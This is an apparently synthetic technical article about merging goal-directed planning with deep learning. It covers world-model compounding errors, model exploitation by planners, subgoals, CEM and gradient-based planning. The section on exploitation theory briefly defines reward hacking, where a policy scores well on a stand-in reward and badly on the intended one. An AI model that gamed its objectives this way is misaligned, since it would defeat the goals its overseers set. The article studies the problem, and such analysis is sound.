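# Combining goal-directed planning with end-to-end deep learning: why it is hard, and the routes through learned abstract states and subgoals

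## What planning is, and what end-to-end learning asks of it

Planning, in artificial intelligence, means working out in advance which actions will lead from the present situation to a goal. A planner is a procedure that compares the predicted outcomes of possible actions and picks a sequence. Route finders, factory schedulers and chess programs all contain some kind of planner. Deep learning instead uses neural networks, which are functions with millions or billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers a single measure of error, called the loss. End-to-end learning means training all the parts of a system together in this way.

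A planner can pursue a goal its designers didn't anticipate and reject a plan that breaks a rule, but someone has to give it a description of the world. A neural network can extract such a description from camera images or text, but the simplest networks map an input directly to an output without comparing possible futures. Researchers have wanted both abilities in one trainable system for more than thirty years, but combining them has proved harder than it sounds.

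### States, actions and goals

A small maze can illustrate the basic terms. In the early 1990s, Richard Sutton's paper *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming* used a 6-by-9 grid with barriers, a start cell and a goal cell. The *state* is whatever the next step depends on, here the cell the agent occupies. The *actions* are up, down, left and right, and a move into a barrier or off the grid leaves the agent where it was. The *reward* is a number the agent receives after every action, which is 1 for entering the goal cell and 0 otherwise. A *goal* is a state, or a condition on states, that the agent should reach. A *policy* is a rule that maps the current state to an action ("in this cell, go right") without comparing possible futures. The *horizon* is the number of steps a plan looks ahead.

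The standard mathematical setting for planning is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a function P(s′ | s, a) that gives the probability of landing in state s′ after taking action a in state s, a reward function, and usually a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, so that a reward t steps away is multiplied by γ^t. "Markov" means that P depends only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. The maze meets this condition. A single camera frame often doesn't, because it doesn't show how fast things are moving, and a learning system then has to build a better state from several frames.

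The value V(s) of a state is the total discounted reward that the best behaviour can be expected to collect from there. It obeys the equation

V(s) = max over a of E[ r + γ V(s′) ]

where r is the immediate reward, s′ the next state and E the average over chance. A state is worth what the best single step out of it brings in, plus the discounted worth of the place where that step leads. Dynamic programming, which the mathematician Richard Bellman developed in the 1950s, solves the equation by sweeping over the states until the values settle. After that, looking one step ahead is enough to act optimally.

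All of this assumes that P is known. When it isn't, a system can estimate it from experience. A *world model* is a learned function that predicts the next state from the current state and an action. Applying it repeatedly to its own output produces a trajectory called a *rollout*.

### Planning as search over predicted futures

Classical planning works on symbols. In STRIPS, which Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson built at the Stanford Research Institute in 1971, a state is a list of true statements. Each action has preconditions, which must be on the list before the action can happen, and effects, which are the statements it adds and deletes. Suppose a household robot has to bring a bottle to the dining room. Carrying it there from the kitchen has two preconditions, that the robot is in the kitchen and that the bottle is too. The action deletes both statements and adds that the robot and the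 bottle are in the dining room. All other statements stay the same. If the robot starts in the hall, the planner tries each action whose preconditions hold, records the resulting lists, and continues from those until a list contains the goal. The resulting plan is to walk to the kitchen, then carry the bottle to the dining room.

If the descriptions are right, such a plan is certain to work, because each action's preconditions hold when that action begins. But a person has to choose the vocabulary and then write the descriptions.

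Control engineers plan with numbers instead. The state of a car, for example, is a vector of positions and speeds, and an action is a steering angle and a pedal position. Their usual method is model predictive control (MPC): plan several steps ahead, execute only the first few, then plan again. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning who was then chief AI scientist at Meta, describes this loop for a system that learns. An encoder turns the sensor readings into a state s[0], and the planner proposes actions a[0], a[1] and so on up to the horizon. The world model computes s[t+1] = Pred(s[t], a[t]) for each step. A cost function C scores every predicted state, and the sum of the scores is the cost of the plan. The planner adjusts the actions repeatedly until the cost is low, then sends the first action to the motors, reads the sensors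 and starts again. Replanning compensates for small errors in the model because each new observation replaces a prediction.

LeCun calls this loop "Mode-2". In "Mode-1", a policy network produces the action in one pass. Mode-2 takes far more computation because the world model must run many times for every decision. LeCun suggests training the policy network to imitate the planner's output, so that behaviour that once needed planning becomes automatic.

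### Gradient descent and the need for a smooth loss

Write L(w) for the loss as a function of the weights w. The gradient ∂L/∂w is a list of slopes, one per weight: how much the loss would change for a tiny change in that weight. A training step moves the weights a short way downhill,

w ← w − η ∂L/∂w

where η, the learning rate, is a small positive number. For a system with many parts in a row, the chain rule of calculus gives the slopes of the early parts by multiplying together the slopes of everything between them and the loss. This is backpropagation. It follows that one part in the middle with a slope of zero wipes out the training signal for everything that reaches the loss only through it.

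End-to-end learning therefore needs a loss that is mostly smooth. The loss may have kinks, and the losses of common networks have many, but almost everywhere a small change in the weights has to produce a small, informative change in the loss. Choosing a plan doesn't meet this requirement. Suppose a network estimates that two routes take 5.0 and 5.2 minutes, and a planner picks the quicker. If a small change in the weights moves the estimates to 5.01 and 5.19, the planner still picks the same route, so a loss that measures travel time doesn't change. Its slope is zero, however wrong the estimates are. If the weights change enough to flip the choice, the loss jumps, and at the jump it has no slope at all. A STRIPS precondition has the same problem, since it either holds or doesn't. Dawid and LeCun (2023) note in a footnote in *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models* that logical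 reasoning is not differentiable, which makes it hard to combine with deep learning.

LeCun points out another obstacle, which is that the quantity an agent tries to minimize depends on how the physical world responds to its actions, and nobody can backpropagate through the world. Without a model, the agent can estimate the gradient only by trying slightly different actions and seeing what happens, which is slow and sometimes dangerous. Besides predicting what actions will do, much of the appeal of a learned world model is that it is itself a network, so gradients can pass through it.

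### The problem as LeCun stated it in 2022

LeCun's position paper, which acknowledges that almost all of its ideas had appeared elsewhere, sets out three challenges for AI research. First, machines should learn to represent the world, predict and act largely by observation, because trial and error in the real world is expensive. Second, they should reason and plan "in ways that are compatible with gradient-based learning". Third, they should represent percepts and action plans at several levels of abstraction and several timescales, so that a long task can be broken down into shorter ones.

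LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, a lecture at the University of Washington, illustrates the levels with a trip from an office at New York University to Paris. The upper-level plan is to get to the airport and catch a plane, which leaves open which airport and airline to use and whether to take a taxi or a train. One level down, the plan is to go down to the street and find a taxi, and the open questions are about traffic and whether to hail a taxi or call one. Leg movements come below that. Nobody could plan the whole trip in leg movements, partly because they depend on much that can't be known in advance, such as where the taxi will stop and who will be standing in the doorway.

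LeCun also remarks that most existing methods of hierarchical planning need someone to define the intermediate actions beforehand, and holds that a system in the spirit of deep learning should learn those too. He proposes an architecture in which every module is differentiable. Its core is the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), a model trained to predict latent states instead of pixels. A latent state is the vector of numbers into which a network encodes an observation, and the encoder can drop unpredictable details. LeCun would stack several such models, with the upper ones predicting further ahead in less detail. The "actions" that an upper level picks would be subgoals, which are conditions for the level below to meet.

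LeCun acknowledges large gaps in the paper. He does not know how the system would learn to split a task into subgoals it can achieve, and he calls hierarchical planning "a largely unsolved problem". He also concedes that differentiable modules may not be enough. Gradient-based search may fail where actions are discrete or where the cost changes abruptly with the actions, and other kinds of search are then needed. Differentiability therefore removes the formal obstacle, but the practical one may remain. Four years later, in the published conversation *Learning Abstractions*, LeCun and Manyika (2026) return to the question of how to reason across levels of abstraction, and LeCun still answers that "we would need hierarchical models".

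### Older roots

Sutton used a maze to test Dyna, an architecture that learned a world model while acting and used it to generate imaginary experience. Dyna applied the same learning rule to real and imaginary steps. Without imaginary steps, it learned only about one more step of the route on each trip through the maze. With 100 imaginary steps for every real one, it had generally found the best path by the fourth trip. Sutton also blocked the short path after 1,000 steps. Two versions of Dyna found the detour about 800 steps later, while a third collected almost no further reward. Dyna plans by using one-step predictions to improve its policy and values, and never lays out a whole sequence of actions. It stored its knowledge in tables with an entry for every state, which Sutton considered a limitation of the results.

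*Learning to Generate Subgoals for Action Sequences* (Schmidhuber, 1991) addresses the problem of levels with three networks. The first can already make certain short trips. The second, an evaluator e(s, g), learns to output 0 if the first network can get from s to g, and 1 if it ends up far away. The third, the subgoal generator, receives a start and a goal and outputs the subgoals between them. Its loss is the sum of ½ e² over all consecutive pairs of points from start to goal. The gradients pass back through frozen copies of the evaluator, so gradient descent searches over subgoals rather than individual actions. In the experiment, a simulated animal could walk in roughly straight lines across a square with an obstacle in the middle. When the start and goal were on opposite sides of the obstacle, the generator found usable subgoals within about ten iterations.

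Schmidhuber and Wahnsiedler (1992), in *Planning Simple Trajectories Using Neural Subgoal Generators*, extended this to a field of several swamps and five subgoals. They reported that the generator often gave poor subgoals for starts and goals outside its training, and that the method needs a differentiable evaluator, which may not be available in some domains. They also expected larger problems to suffer from local minima, which are solutions that no small change improves although better ones exist elsewhere.

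### What good subgoals would save

Subgoals are useful because they can make the search much smaller. Minsky (1961), in *Steps toward Artificial Intelligence*, called plain search through a large space of attempts "enormously inefficient". With four actions available at each step, as in the maze, a 48-step task has 4^48 action sequences, or about 8 × 10^28. A computer that checked a billion of them per second would need about 2.5 trillion years. If the planner is given a good subgoal every eight steps, five along the way and then the goal itself, it needs only six searches of 4^8 = 65,536 sequences each, or 393,216 sequences in all. The same computer would check these in less than a millisecond.

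Most of the difficulty now lies in finding good subgoals. The count assumes that they are given before the search begins, so it leaves out the work of finding them. It also assumes that the lower level can reach each subgoal from the one before in the eight steps available, which is what a zero from Schmidhuber's evaluator stands for. Finally, it assumes that the subgoals lie on a good route, since six perfect short searches between badly placed points still produce a detour. Choosing among candidate subgoals can still be manageable. With 100 candidates for each of the five intermediate points, one search from the start and one from every candidate make 501 searches, or about 33 million sequences. But the planner still needs a way to propose candidates that include good ones.

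Planning in the maze takes far fewer than 4^48 predictions because most sequences pass through the same few cells. With at most 54 cells and four actions, dynamic programming over 48 steps needs no more than 48 × 54 × 4 = 10,368 one-step predictions. The number of sequences becomes a real problem when nobody can list the states, as with camera images or the joint angles of a robot arm, where two different sequences hardly ever arrive at exactly the same state. An abstract state merges many detailed states and keeps only what a plan needs, in an attempt to make the list short again. Chance makes planning harder still, because if each step can turn out in k ways, LeCun notes, the number of predicted trajectories grows as k^t over t steps. With k = 2, a single sequence of 48 actions has about 2.8 × 10^14 possible futures.

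Planning with a learned model has other difficulties besides size. The model's errors grow over a rollout, and a search for the lowest-cost plan tends to select plans whose cost the model underestimates. Sampling-based search needs many rollouts, while gradient-based search has trouble with the abrupt changes in cost that LeCun mentions. Training a network through a planner runs into the same zero slope as in the example of the two routes. A low average loss also does not guarantee that any particular plan will satisfy a constraint.

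Some proposed remedies change the state, by learning abstract states that suit a planner or symbols that a planner like STRIPS can use. Others make each planning step longer. These include options, which are subpolicies with rules for where they may start and when they stop; subgoals that a high-level policy passes to a low-level one; and world models at several timescales, which let a planner work from coarse steps to fine ones. Large language models now plan by writing out steps in text, mostly without any of this machinery, and the case for the other routes depends on what they can do that planning in text cannot.

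## How prediction errors grow and why planners exploit them

### Two errors in every rollout

A world model usually learns from single steps that start in real states. In a rollout, only the first state is real. From the second step on, the model's input is its own slightly wrong prediction, and the error in that input combines with the error the model would make even on a real state. Asadi, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *Combating the Compounding-Error Problem with a Multi-step Model*, call these predicted inputs "fake", since they may be states that cannot occur. For example, the training data for a model of a ball and a cup contains no ball halfway through the cup's wall, so training does not determine what the model predicts from that state.

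A short calculation shows how the errors interact. Let e[t] be the distance between the predicted and the real state after t steps of the same actions. Suppose the model's one-step error on real states is at most ε, and that two inputs a distance d apart lead to predictions at most L × d apart. The number L, called a Lipschitz constant, measures how sensitive the model is to its input. Then

e[t+1] ≤ L e[t] + ε

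because the model stretches the old error by a factor of at most L and adds a new error of at most ε. The rollout starts from a real state, so e[0] = 0, e[1] ≤ ε and e[2] ≤ ε + Lε. After H steps,

e[H] ≤ ε (1 + L + … + L^(H−1)) = ε (L^H − 1)/(L − 1)

With ε = 0.01 and L = 1.1, the bound is about 0.16 at H = 10 and 11.6 at H = 50, so making the horizon five times as long makes the bound 73 times as large. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the same exponential rate. If L is 1, the sum is Hε, which grows linearly and reaches 0.5 at 50 steps. If L is below 1, old errors shrink at every step and the total never exceeds ε/(1 − L), which is 0.1 for L = 0.9.

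The bound describes the worst case, in which every new error is as large as possible and points in the worst direction. Measured errors can grow much more slowly. On Reacher, a task with a simulated jointed arm, *HaM-World* (2026) reports that its model's squared error rises from 1.28 after 3 steps to 14.05 after 20. The square root of that error grows 3.3-fold over almost seven times as many steps. The squared error of TD-MPC2, a rival model, rises only from 3.34 to 3.68, so HaM-World's model is more accurate after 3 steps but much less accurate after 20.

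A network's design can also prevent its predictions from exploding. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025) uses layer normalisation, which rescales the network's internal features to a fixed length. This limits how far the predicted state can move in one step, so H steps can move it at most H times that distance. The predictions stay within a finite range, though they can still be wrong. Without the rescaling, the model's predictions diverged after about ten steps.

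### From wrong states to wrong values

A planner compares plans by their total predicted reward, and an early prediction error can make every later reward prediction wrong. In the bound that Asadi and colleagues derive for one-step models, the error at step h of a plan with horizon H therefore counts H − h times, once for each remaining step. If the one-step error is the same at every step, the bound on the error in total reward grows with the square of the horizon.

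The simulation lemma, which Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced, covers environments with chance. Let δ be the largest total variation distance between the true and the learned probabilities of the next state, taken over all states and actions. This distance is the share of probability that the model puts in the wrong place. Let h = 1/(1 − γ) be the effective horizon, roughly the number of steps that matter under the discount factor γ, and let rewards lie between 0 and 1. For any fixed policy, the value in the model and the value in the world then differ by at most

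B = h(h − 1)δ / (1 + (h − 1)δ)

Sam Lobel and Ronald Parr proved this tight bound in 2024; the form here is rearranged from *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026). With δ = 0.01, B is 0.83 out of a possible 10 when h = 10, but 49.7 out of a possible 100 when h = 100. A model that misplaces one percent of the probability can thus be off by about half the maximum possible return over a long horizon.

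### Why search makes the errors worse

The simulation lemma assumes a fixed policy, but a planner chooses among many candidate plans and tends to pick one whose cost the model underestimates. Suppose 100 plans all have a true cost of 10, and the model's estimates are off by independent random amounts with a standard deviation of 1. The estimates are right on average, but the lowest will typically be about 7.5. With 10,000 plans, it will be about 6.2. The chosen plan's true cost is still 10, so the longer search has only found a larger underestimate.

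Model exploitation means choosing actions that score well in the model because the model is wrong about them. *Learning Dynamics Models for Model Predictive Agents* (Lutter, Hasenclever and colleagues, 2021) describes examples in simulated robots. In a task where a cup has to catch a ball on a string, the learned model predicted collisions correctly for ordinary action sequences, but the planner found sequences for which the predicted ball passed through the bottom of the cup. The model of a humanoid was poor in general, and the planner found actions for which the predicted body floated in mid-air.

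Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, measured the effect inside a single search. Their planner used the cross-entropy method (CEM), which samples action sequences, keeps the best and samples again around them. Their world model was DINO-WM, which predicts the features that a pretrained vision network extracts from images. They tested the planner on 148 problems from the Wall task, in which an agent has to go through a door between two rooms, and executed the current plan after every iteration. Success peaked at 56% after 11 iterations, then fell to 39% after 30 and 28% after 60, while the predicted cost that the planner was minimizing kept falling. The plan after 30 iterations failed on 52% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved.

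They also compared candidate plans with each other. At iteration 10, 85% of a difference in predicted cost between candidates carried over to their true costs. By iteration 20, only 44% did, so most of the predicted difference came from model error, and CEM was choosing plans based on that error.

The Wall figures partly reflect a fault in the data. In the released training set, the agent moves twice as far in the images as in the stored positions, and the planner exploited the resulting error by choosing actions that were too large. After the researchers fine-tuned the model on corrected positions, the final plan failed on only 5% of the problems already solved. But bad labels don't explain all the failures. Of thirteen combinations of world model, task and planner, seven later failed on between 14% and 68% of the problems they had solved, and the other six on at most 8%. Exploitation is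 therefore common in these systems but not universal. It is also hard to detect from the model's own predictions. On Wall, the predicted cost separated failing plans from working ones barely better than chance.

### A theory of exploitation

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* defines exploitation through rankings. Write J(π) for the expected discounted reward of a policy π in the real environment and Ĵ(π) for its value in the model. The model is exploitable on a set of policies if the set contains two policies π and π′ with

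J(π) > J(π′) and Ĵ(π′) > Ĵ(π)

In words, the policy with the higher value in the real environment has the lower value in the model. By the main theorem, such a reversal is almost unavoidable when the set of policies contains an open set, meaning it includes some policy together with every sufficiently small change to its action probabilities. The only exceptions are pairs of transition models that rank all policies identically, or pairs in which at least one model gives every policy the same value.

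The proof treats J and Ĵ as functions of the action probabilities. If their gradients point in different directions anywhere, some small step increases one function and decreases the other, and the policies before and after that step form a reversed pair. If the gradients point in the same direction throughout an open region, the agreement extends to the whole space because both functions are ratios of polynomials in the action probabilities, and the two models therefore rank all policies the same way.

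The definition copies one that Joar Skalse and colleagues gave in 2022 for reward hacking, in which a policy does well on a stand-in reward and badly on the intended one. They compared two reward functions in one environment, while the newer work compares two transition models under one reward. The same landscape argument applies to both. Any case of exploitation can be restated as reward hacking by keeping the true environment and writing a reward that favours the wrong policy. Not every case of reward hacking can be restated as exploitation, because when each action's reward is the same in every state, a wrong reward can mislead an agent but a wrong transition model cannot.

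For a finite list of policies, apart from a degenerate case, there is always an imperfect but informative reward function that never reverses their true order. Transition models have no such guarantee, but this is less serious than it sounds. The counterexample in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* is a task where the guarantee fails because every possible model ranks the three available policies correctly.

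To obtain a positive result, the same work ignores small reversals. Call a model exploitable by a margin m if the real values of the two policies differ by more than m in one direction and the model's values differ by more than m in the other. This cannot happen as long as the effective horizon 1/(1 − γ) is no longer than the safe horizon

H(m, δ) = [ (1 + m) + √((1 − m)² + 4m/δ) ] / 2

The formula follows from the simulation lemma. If the model ranks two policies in the wrong order, and the gap between them exceeds m both in the model and in reality, then the model's errors on the two policies must add up to more than 2m. Each error is at most B, so B must exceed m. Solving B = m for the horizon gives the formula, which assumes finitely many states and actions, rewards between 0 and 1, and the δ of the simulation lemma. For m = 1, the safe horizon is 11 steps when δ = 0.01 and 101 steps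 when δ = 0.0001, so a model has to become about a hundred times more accurate before the planner can safely look ten times further ahead.

### What a reversed ranking costs

The theorem proves that a reversed pair exists, but not that a planner will choose the wrong member of the pair or lose much by doing so. The planner's loss depends on the policy that the model ranks first, and the simulation lemma limits the loss from following that policy to 2B. At δ = 0.01 and h = 10, this is about 1.7 out of a possible 10.

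The theorem also holds if the set contains only policies whose values are within some small distance of the best, which are the ones a good planner would consider. The real values of two such policies differ by no more than that distance, so a reversal between them loses little value. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* notes that small, rare reversals are unlikely to matter in practice. The safe-horizon formula gives a tight bound for some pairs of models but can be far too pessimistic for others. For two exploitable pairs of models with three states, the paper computes largest reversals of 0.66 and 4.35, while the formula rules out only reversals larger than 8.79 and 8.52.

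The safe horizon is also hard to use in practice because it depends on the worst δ over all states and actions, including those that never appear in the training data. If the model is completely wrong about a single state and action, then δ = 1 and the safe horizon shrinks to 1 + m steps, however good the model is elsewhere. Nobody can measure this maximum for a network that works on camera images. The theorem is best read as a reason not to expect a learned model to be free of reversals. Experiments like those of Tian and colleagues, in which a search found damaging errors in the model, are needed to measure how much harm the reversals do.

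### Why low prediction error is a poor guide

Judging models by how they rank plans helps to explain an older result. Lutter and colleagues trained many models on the same data, planned with each, and found that mean squared prediction error, the usual training loss, was a poor guide to which of two models would plan better. Training models to predict more steps ahead kept reducing the error, but in two of the tasks the reward also fell beyond a certain number of steps. In the ball-and-cup task, only models with a coarse time step earned a high reward, although their error was ten times that of models with finer steps. The exact path of the ball after a bounce hardly matters for catching it, but a model that predicts the ball will pass through the cup ruins the plan.

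In *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning*, Min, Li and colleagues (2026) started many candidate action sequences from the same state and split the prediction error into a part shared by all candidates and a part that differs between them. A model that places every outcome ten centimetres too far to the right has a large shared error but may still rank the plans correctly. Confusing which of two pushes sends a block left may produce only a small error, but it leads to the wrong choice. The shared part was larger in 14 of 16 combinations of model and task. In six of those 14, correcting only the differences between candidates improved the ranking more than correcting only the shared part, even though it left more total error.

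Those corrections used the true outcomes, which a real planner doesn't have. In a separate test with another model, correcting the shared part worked better on two tasks, so neither part is always the better one to correct. One training objective reduced the error in the differences by 8% on Reacher but did not clearly change the success rate (−2.3 percentage points, interval −8.1 to 3.5).

### Remedies and what they cost

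Tian and colleagues tried several remedies on the same problems, and the table shows the share of problems solved. In Cube, a robot arm moves a cube. TwoRoom is another navigation task with a door. The experiments on both tasks use LeWM, a JEPA trained end to end.

| Method | Wall | Cube | TwoRoom |
|---|---|---|---|
| CEM, 30 iterations, one plan | 0.39 | 0.64 | 0.77 |
| Actions limited to the range of the training data | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.70 |
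| Search stopped early | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| Penalty for disagreement among five models | 0.61 | – | – |
| Round-trip check | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| Replanning | 0.88 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Replanning with round-trip check | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.87 |

Their own proposal, the round-trip check, uses a small extra network to estimate, from two consecutive predicted states, the sum of the actions that would lead from one to the other. If the estimate doesn't match the planned actions, the planner penalizes the plan. The check adds at most 3.1% to the planning time and doesn't change the world model. It brought no significant gain for planners that rarely lost solved problems, and in one such case success dropped from 0.67 to 0.52, so it is worth first testing whether a planner needs the check.

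**Multi-step models.** Asadi and colleagues avoid fake inputs by training a separate function for each number of steps, which predicts the outcome of a whole action sequence directly from the real starting state. The main term of their bound on the value error then grows with H instead of H². In three small control tasks, the multi-step model always did at least as well as the one-step model. However, this approach requires training H functions instead of one, and they must generalise over increasingly long action sequences. An alternative that needs only one function is to train the one-step model on its own rollouts. For Lutter and colleagues, this worked best with rollouts of 3 to 5 steps, although most of their planners looked 50 or more steps ahead. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar, 2026) found that neither training on longer rollouts nor using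 a predictor 81 times larger usefully extended the planning horizon.

**Adaptive horizons.** A model may be reliable in some states and useless in others. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Xiao, Wu and colleagues, 2019) trained an additional function to estimate how much model error accumulates from each state, and gave long rollouts less weight where the estimate was high. In a four-room maze, with a model that was perfect in three rooms and entirely wrong in the fourth, learning with a fixed horizon diverged. The adaptive version kept long horizons where the model was correct and beat a learner that used no model. The method depends on the error estimate being right.

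Ni and colleagues train policies from fixed datasets and end a rollout when an ensemble, a group of separately trained models, disagrees more than it does anywhere in the training data. Their rollouts typically run for 64 to 512 steps. When they used a stricter limit, the 90th percentile of disagreement, the average score on twelve locomotion datasets fell from 80.1 to 22.5. A short rollout has to end with a learned estimate of all later reward, and in their system that estimate was far too optimistic. *Efficient VLA Reinforcement Learning via Subchunk Rollouts in Latent World Models* (2026) likewise found that imagined rollouts of 50 steps trained better policies than rollouts of 10 or 25. Whether to follow the common advice to keep rollouts short therefore depends on the estimate used where the rollout ends. Long rollouts do not always work well, though. In mazes that a simulated ant has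 to cross, Ni and colleagues scored 28.8, against 64.9 for the best earlier model-based method.

**Ensembles and pessimism.** An ensemble can also be used to lower the score of plans on which its members disagree. Computation grows in proportion to the number of members. Lutter and colleagues saw little gain beyond five, but in the long rollouts of Ni and colleagues the average score rose from 65.9 with 5 members to 71.6 with 20 and 80.1 with 100. Members trained on the same data can all make the same mistake and so not disagree about it. This may be why the ensemble helped only moderately on Wall, where all the members learned from the same faulty positions.

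Pessimism can also hurt performance, since an unfamiliar action may be the best one. Ni and colleagues illustrate this with a choice between two slot machines, where the data cover only one. A sufficiently pessimistic agent never tries the other, even if it pays more. When they added a penalty for disagreement to their method, a weak penalty barely changed the average score, while the strongest cut it from 80.1 to 57.4. On one dataset, however, a penalty nearly doubled the score, from 54.2 to 105.8, so how much pessimism helps depends on the data. Their method without pessimism scored slightly below the best pessimistic method on average.

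**Regularised plans.** Arumugam, Abel and colleagues (2018), in *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, compare exploitation with overfitting, where a learner fits the accidents of its data. In planner overfitting, the plan fits the accidents of the model. Their remedy is to let the planner choose only from a restricted set of policies. The loss compared with the best possible policy is then at most

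(value lost by the restriction) + 2 × (largest value error of the model on any policy in the set)

A larger set reduces the value lost by the restriction but gives the planner more errors to exploit. One way to restrict the set is to plan with a lower discount factor, as Nan Jiang and colleagues proposed in 2015. Another is to plan as if the agent will sometimes act at random, which makes it harder to fit a policy to the model's errors. In random environments with ten states, a moderate amount of either restriction worked best, and the best amount shrank as the model was trained on more data. A lower discount factor also gives distant rewards less weight, so it suits tasks in which little depends on the far future.

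**Frequent replanning**, as in model predictive control, removes the accumulated input error at every new plan, but it doesn't prevent exploitation, because each new search can find the model's mistakes again. The good result on Wall is also partly due to early stopping, since the standard procedure for that task ends each search after 10 iterations, before the plans deteriorate. On Cube, replanning alone helped less than the round-trip check did without replanning. Replanning also requires a new search each time, and it cannot help if the first action does irreversible damage.

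Replanning also does not help when a planner's rollouts are too short to distinguish a good first step from a bad one. Alrasheed and colleagues found that a five-step rollout guided a robot reliably only towards targets five to ten control steps away, while their tasks took 16 to 53. Even when they replaced the model with the real simulator, success fell from 92% to 41% as the target moved from five steps ahead to twenty, so better prediction alone would not have been enough. They conclude that future world models will have to produce their own intermediate targets or learn to plan reliably towards distant ones.

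## Searching for a plan by sampling or by gradient descent

Once training is over, a planner leaves the weights of the world model alone and looks for actions. Let z[1] be the latent state of the current camera image and z_goal the latent state of an image of the goal. The model f predicts ẑ[t+1] = f(ẑ[t], a[t]), starting from ẑ[1] = z[1], and the planner tries to

minimise over a[1], …, a[H]: C = ‖ẑ[H+1] − z_goal‖²

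C is the squared distance between the last predicted state and the goal. Sampling planners such as CEM only compute C for the action sequences they try, while gradient planners also compute how C would change with each action.

### How the cross-entropy method searches

CEM keeps a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for every number in the plan. In the version that Cai, Stolzenburg and Obst (2026), in *World-Model Gradient Refinement in CEM*, describe, each iteration has four steps:

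1. Draw N action sequences at random around μ with spread σ, and clip them to the allowed range.
2. Roll out each sequence in the model and compute its cost.
3. Keep the K cheapest sequences, the elites.
4. Replace μ and σ by the mean and standard deviation of the elites, with a lower limit on σ so that the search doesn't narrow too early.

After the last iteration, the planner returns the best-scoring sequence it has found. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues, 2025) uses N = 300, K = 30 and 30 iterations, or 9,000 rollouts per plan.

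The model's ranking determines both which plan CEM returns and where CEM samples next. Cai and colleagues measured the second effect on a simulated walker and a simulated cheetah. They replaced only the first set of elites with the 32 sequences that performed best in the simulator, then used the same imperfect model for the remaining three iterations. The true cost of the final plan fell in all 12 combinations of task and trained network. A real planner can't do this, since it would have to execute every candidate first.

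Planning with a learned model can fail in two ways. In a ranking error, the model gives a higher score to an action sequence that is worse in reality. In a search error, the search misses a sequence that the model would have scored higher than the one chosen. More search can reduce only search errors.

### Gradient descent on the actions

A gradient planner starts from a random action sequence, rolls it out, computes C, and backpropagates through the whole rollout to the actions. It then updates every action at once,

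a[t] ← a[t] − η ∂C/∂a[t]

and repeats. This is the weight update of ordinary training with the roles reversed: the weights stay fixed and the inputs move.

In *Scalable Planning with Deep Neural Network Learned Transition Models*, Wu, Say and Sanner (2019) used this method to control reservoirs, heating systems and a moving agent. Their planner, TF-Plan, optimised many random starts in parallel and kept the best result, because any single start might end in a local minimum. They also built a planner that finds the exact optimal plan under the learned model. On the larger reservoir problems, that planner did worse than TF-Plan because errors in the model led its plans past safe water levels.

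Gradient planning needs far fewer rollouts than CEM. Cai and colleagues count a gradient evaluation as three rollouts, one for the forward pass and two for the backward pass. By that count, the 100 gradient steps that Agrawal and colleagues use take about as much compute as 300 rollouts, one thirtieth of their CEM budget. Gradient planning can still take longer to run, because a GPU can run all the rollouts of a CEM iteration in parallel, while each gradient step has to wait for the one before. When Cai and colleagues gave both methods the same budget, plain CEM took 8 milliseconds per decision and a version with added gradient steps took 41.

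### Why long rollouts give bad gradients

The first action affects the final state only through all the states in between. Let J[t] = ∂f/∂z be the Jacobian at step t, the table of slopes that describes how a small change in the current state changes the next one, and let B[t] = ∂f/∂a be the same table for the action. By the chain rule,

∂C/∂a[1] = 2 (ẑ[H+1] − z_goal)ᵀ J[H] J[H−1] … J[2] B[1]

This is a product of H Jacobians, one for each application of the model. The gradient for the last action contains only B[H].

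Suppose each J multiplied a change by 0.8. With a horizon of 50, the effect of the first action would be multiplied by 0.8^49, or about 0.00002. If each J multiplied by 1.2, the effect would grow about 7,600-fold. With a horizon of 5, the factors are only 0.41 and 2.1. A real model can shrink changes in some directions and stretch them in others, and then no single learning rate suits the whole plan.

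Wang, Bounou and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Straightening for Latent Planning*, bound this effect for linear models of the form z[t+1] = A z[t] + B a[t]. They use the condition number, which is the ratio of the steepest to the shallowest curvature of the cost. Gradient descent needs more steps as it grows. If A differs from the identity matrix by at most ε, the condition number is at most

κ(B)² × ((1 + ε)/(1 − ε))^(2(H−1))

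where κ(B) is the condition number of B. For ε = 0.1, the second factor is 5 at H = 5 and about 350 million at H = 50. This is again a worst case, but the growth isn't always an artefact of a loose bound. Psenka, Rabbat and colleagues (2026), in *Parallel Stochastic Gradient-Based Planning for World Models*, prove that if A stretches some direction by a factor λ > 1, and the actions can push the state in that direction, then the steepest curvature grows at least as fast as λ^(2(H−1)).

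The bound suggests training the encoder so that ε is small. Wang and colleagues add a penalty whenever two successive steps of a latent trajectory point in different directions. They tested this on a U-shaped maze with goals at most 25 steps away, executing each plan without replanning. With the features of a pretrained vision network, gradient planning solved 35% of the problems and CEM solved 88%. With a small trained layer on top of those features, gradient planning solved 44% and CEM 75%. Adding the penalty raised both to 94%, though CEM took about ten times as long as gradient planning.

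### Why detours trap the search

Even with accurate gradients, a planner can get stuck in a local minimum. Suppose an agent stands at a wall, the goal is one metre away on the other side, and the only door is five metres to the left. Any small change to the plan "stay here" leaves the agent on the wrong side and no closer to the goal, so a gradient planner that reaches this plan stops there. CEM can escape if one of its samples goes through the door and back to the goal, but such samples become rarer as the detour gets longer.

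If the horizon covers only five metres of walking, even a perfect search fails, because the lowest-cost plan is to stay. Staying has a cost of 1, while the plan that ends at the door has a cost of about 25.

Pushing tasks have the same structure. In PushT, an agent has to push a T-shaped block into a given position, and it may have to move around the block before it can push in the right direction. Psenka and colleagues plot the distance to the goal along a successful PushT trajectory, and the distance rises before it falls.

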